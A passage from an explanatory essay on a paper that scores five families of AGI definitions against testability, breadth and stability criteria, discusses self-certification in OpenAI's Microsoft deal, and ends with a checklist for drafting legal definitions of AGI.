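The framework doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements it is meant to reveal. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. A definition can be right even if its author has an interest in the verdict, but in OpenAI's original arrangement with Microsoft, the company that could benefit from a declaration of AGI also certified it. The expert panel would have addressed the self-certification, although the announcement did not say who would choose the experts.

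The paper applies the framework to the claim, typical of 2023 to 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It groups definitions into five families, represented here by the definitions it scored.

| Family | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Can pass |
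| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Does not pass |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Does not pass |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Does not pass |

The claim could pass only under the first family of definitions, and only if one accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. Its comparison with a well-educated adult comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, but it omits their requirement that a system match such an adult on every ability. A sixth position, that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable, provides no test for the claim.

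A single author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, chose the definitions, sorted them into families, wrote the claim and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other people need to score the definitions independently before the framework counts as validated. The choice of claim also partly determined the result, since a claim about outperforming people on many tasks naturally does best under a definition that requires little else. The evidence is also old, because the verdict under Chollet's definition relied on the 2025 contest results for ARC-AGI-2, which AI systems have since far surpassed.

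For drafters, the table's most useful warning is that no definition scores high on stability. Even the careful ones don't specify who may change the tasks or weights, or what happens to earlier results after a change. These gaps matter little in a research paper, but they would matter to a company that had spent a billion dollars complying with a rule based on such a definition.

The paper's criteria are for deciding whether a system has met a definition, and the paper says their importance would change for other purposes. For instance, some false alarms are acceptable in a rule that triggers safety measures, because missing a real danger could be much worse. That makes the precursor list in the Sanders–Casar bill easier to defend than the same list in a contract, where a false alarm transfers money to the wrong party. The bill's defenders would still have to show that false alarms do less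 harm than the danger the list guards against.

### A checklist for drafting

- Ask whether the text needs a definition of intelligence at all. A date, a price or a named activity may do the job.
- If it does, state the tasks, comparison group, time, tools, success rate and cost, as in a qualified name.
- Say whether the system must be possible to build, on sale or in use.
- If there are several conditions, say whether a system has to meet one, all or a certain share of them.
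- Name who decides, and choose somebody who neither gains nor loses by the answer. Provide for an appeal.
- Say who may change the definition, and apply changes only to later cases.
- Before adopting the wording, ask several people to apply it separately to existing systems and to a few borderline inventions. Rewrite it if they disagree about what it covers, or if it covers something it shouldn't.
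- In a survey, ask about the same event in at least two ways and publish both answers.
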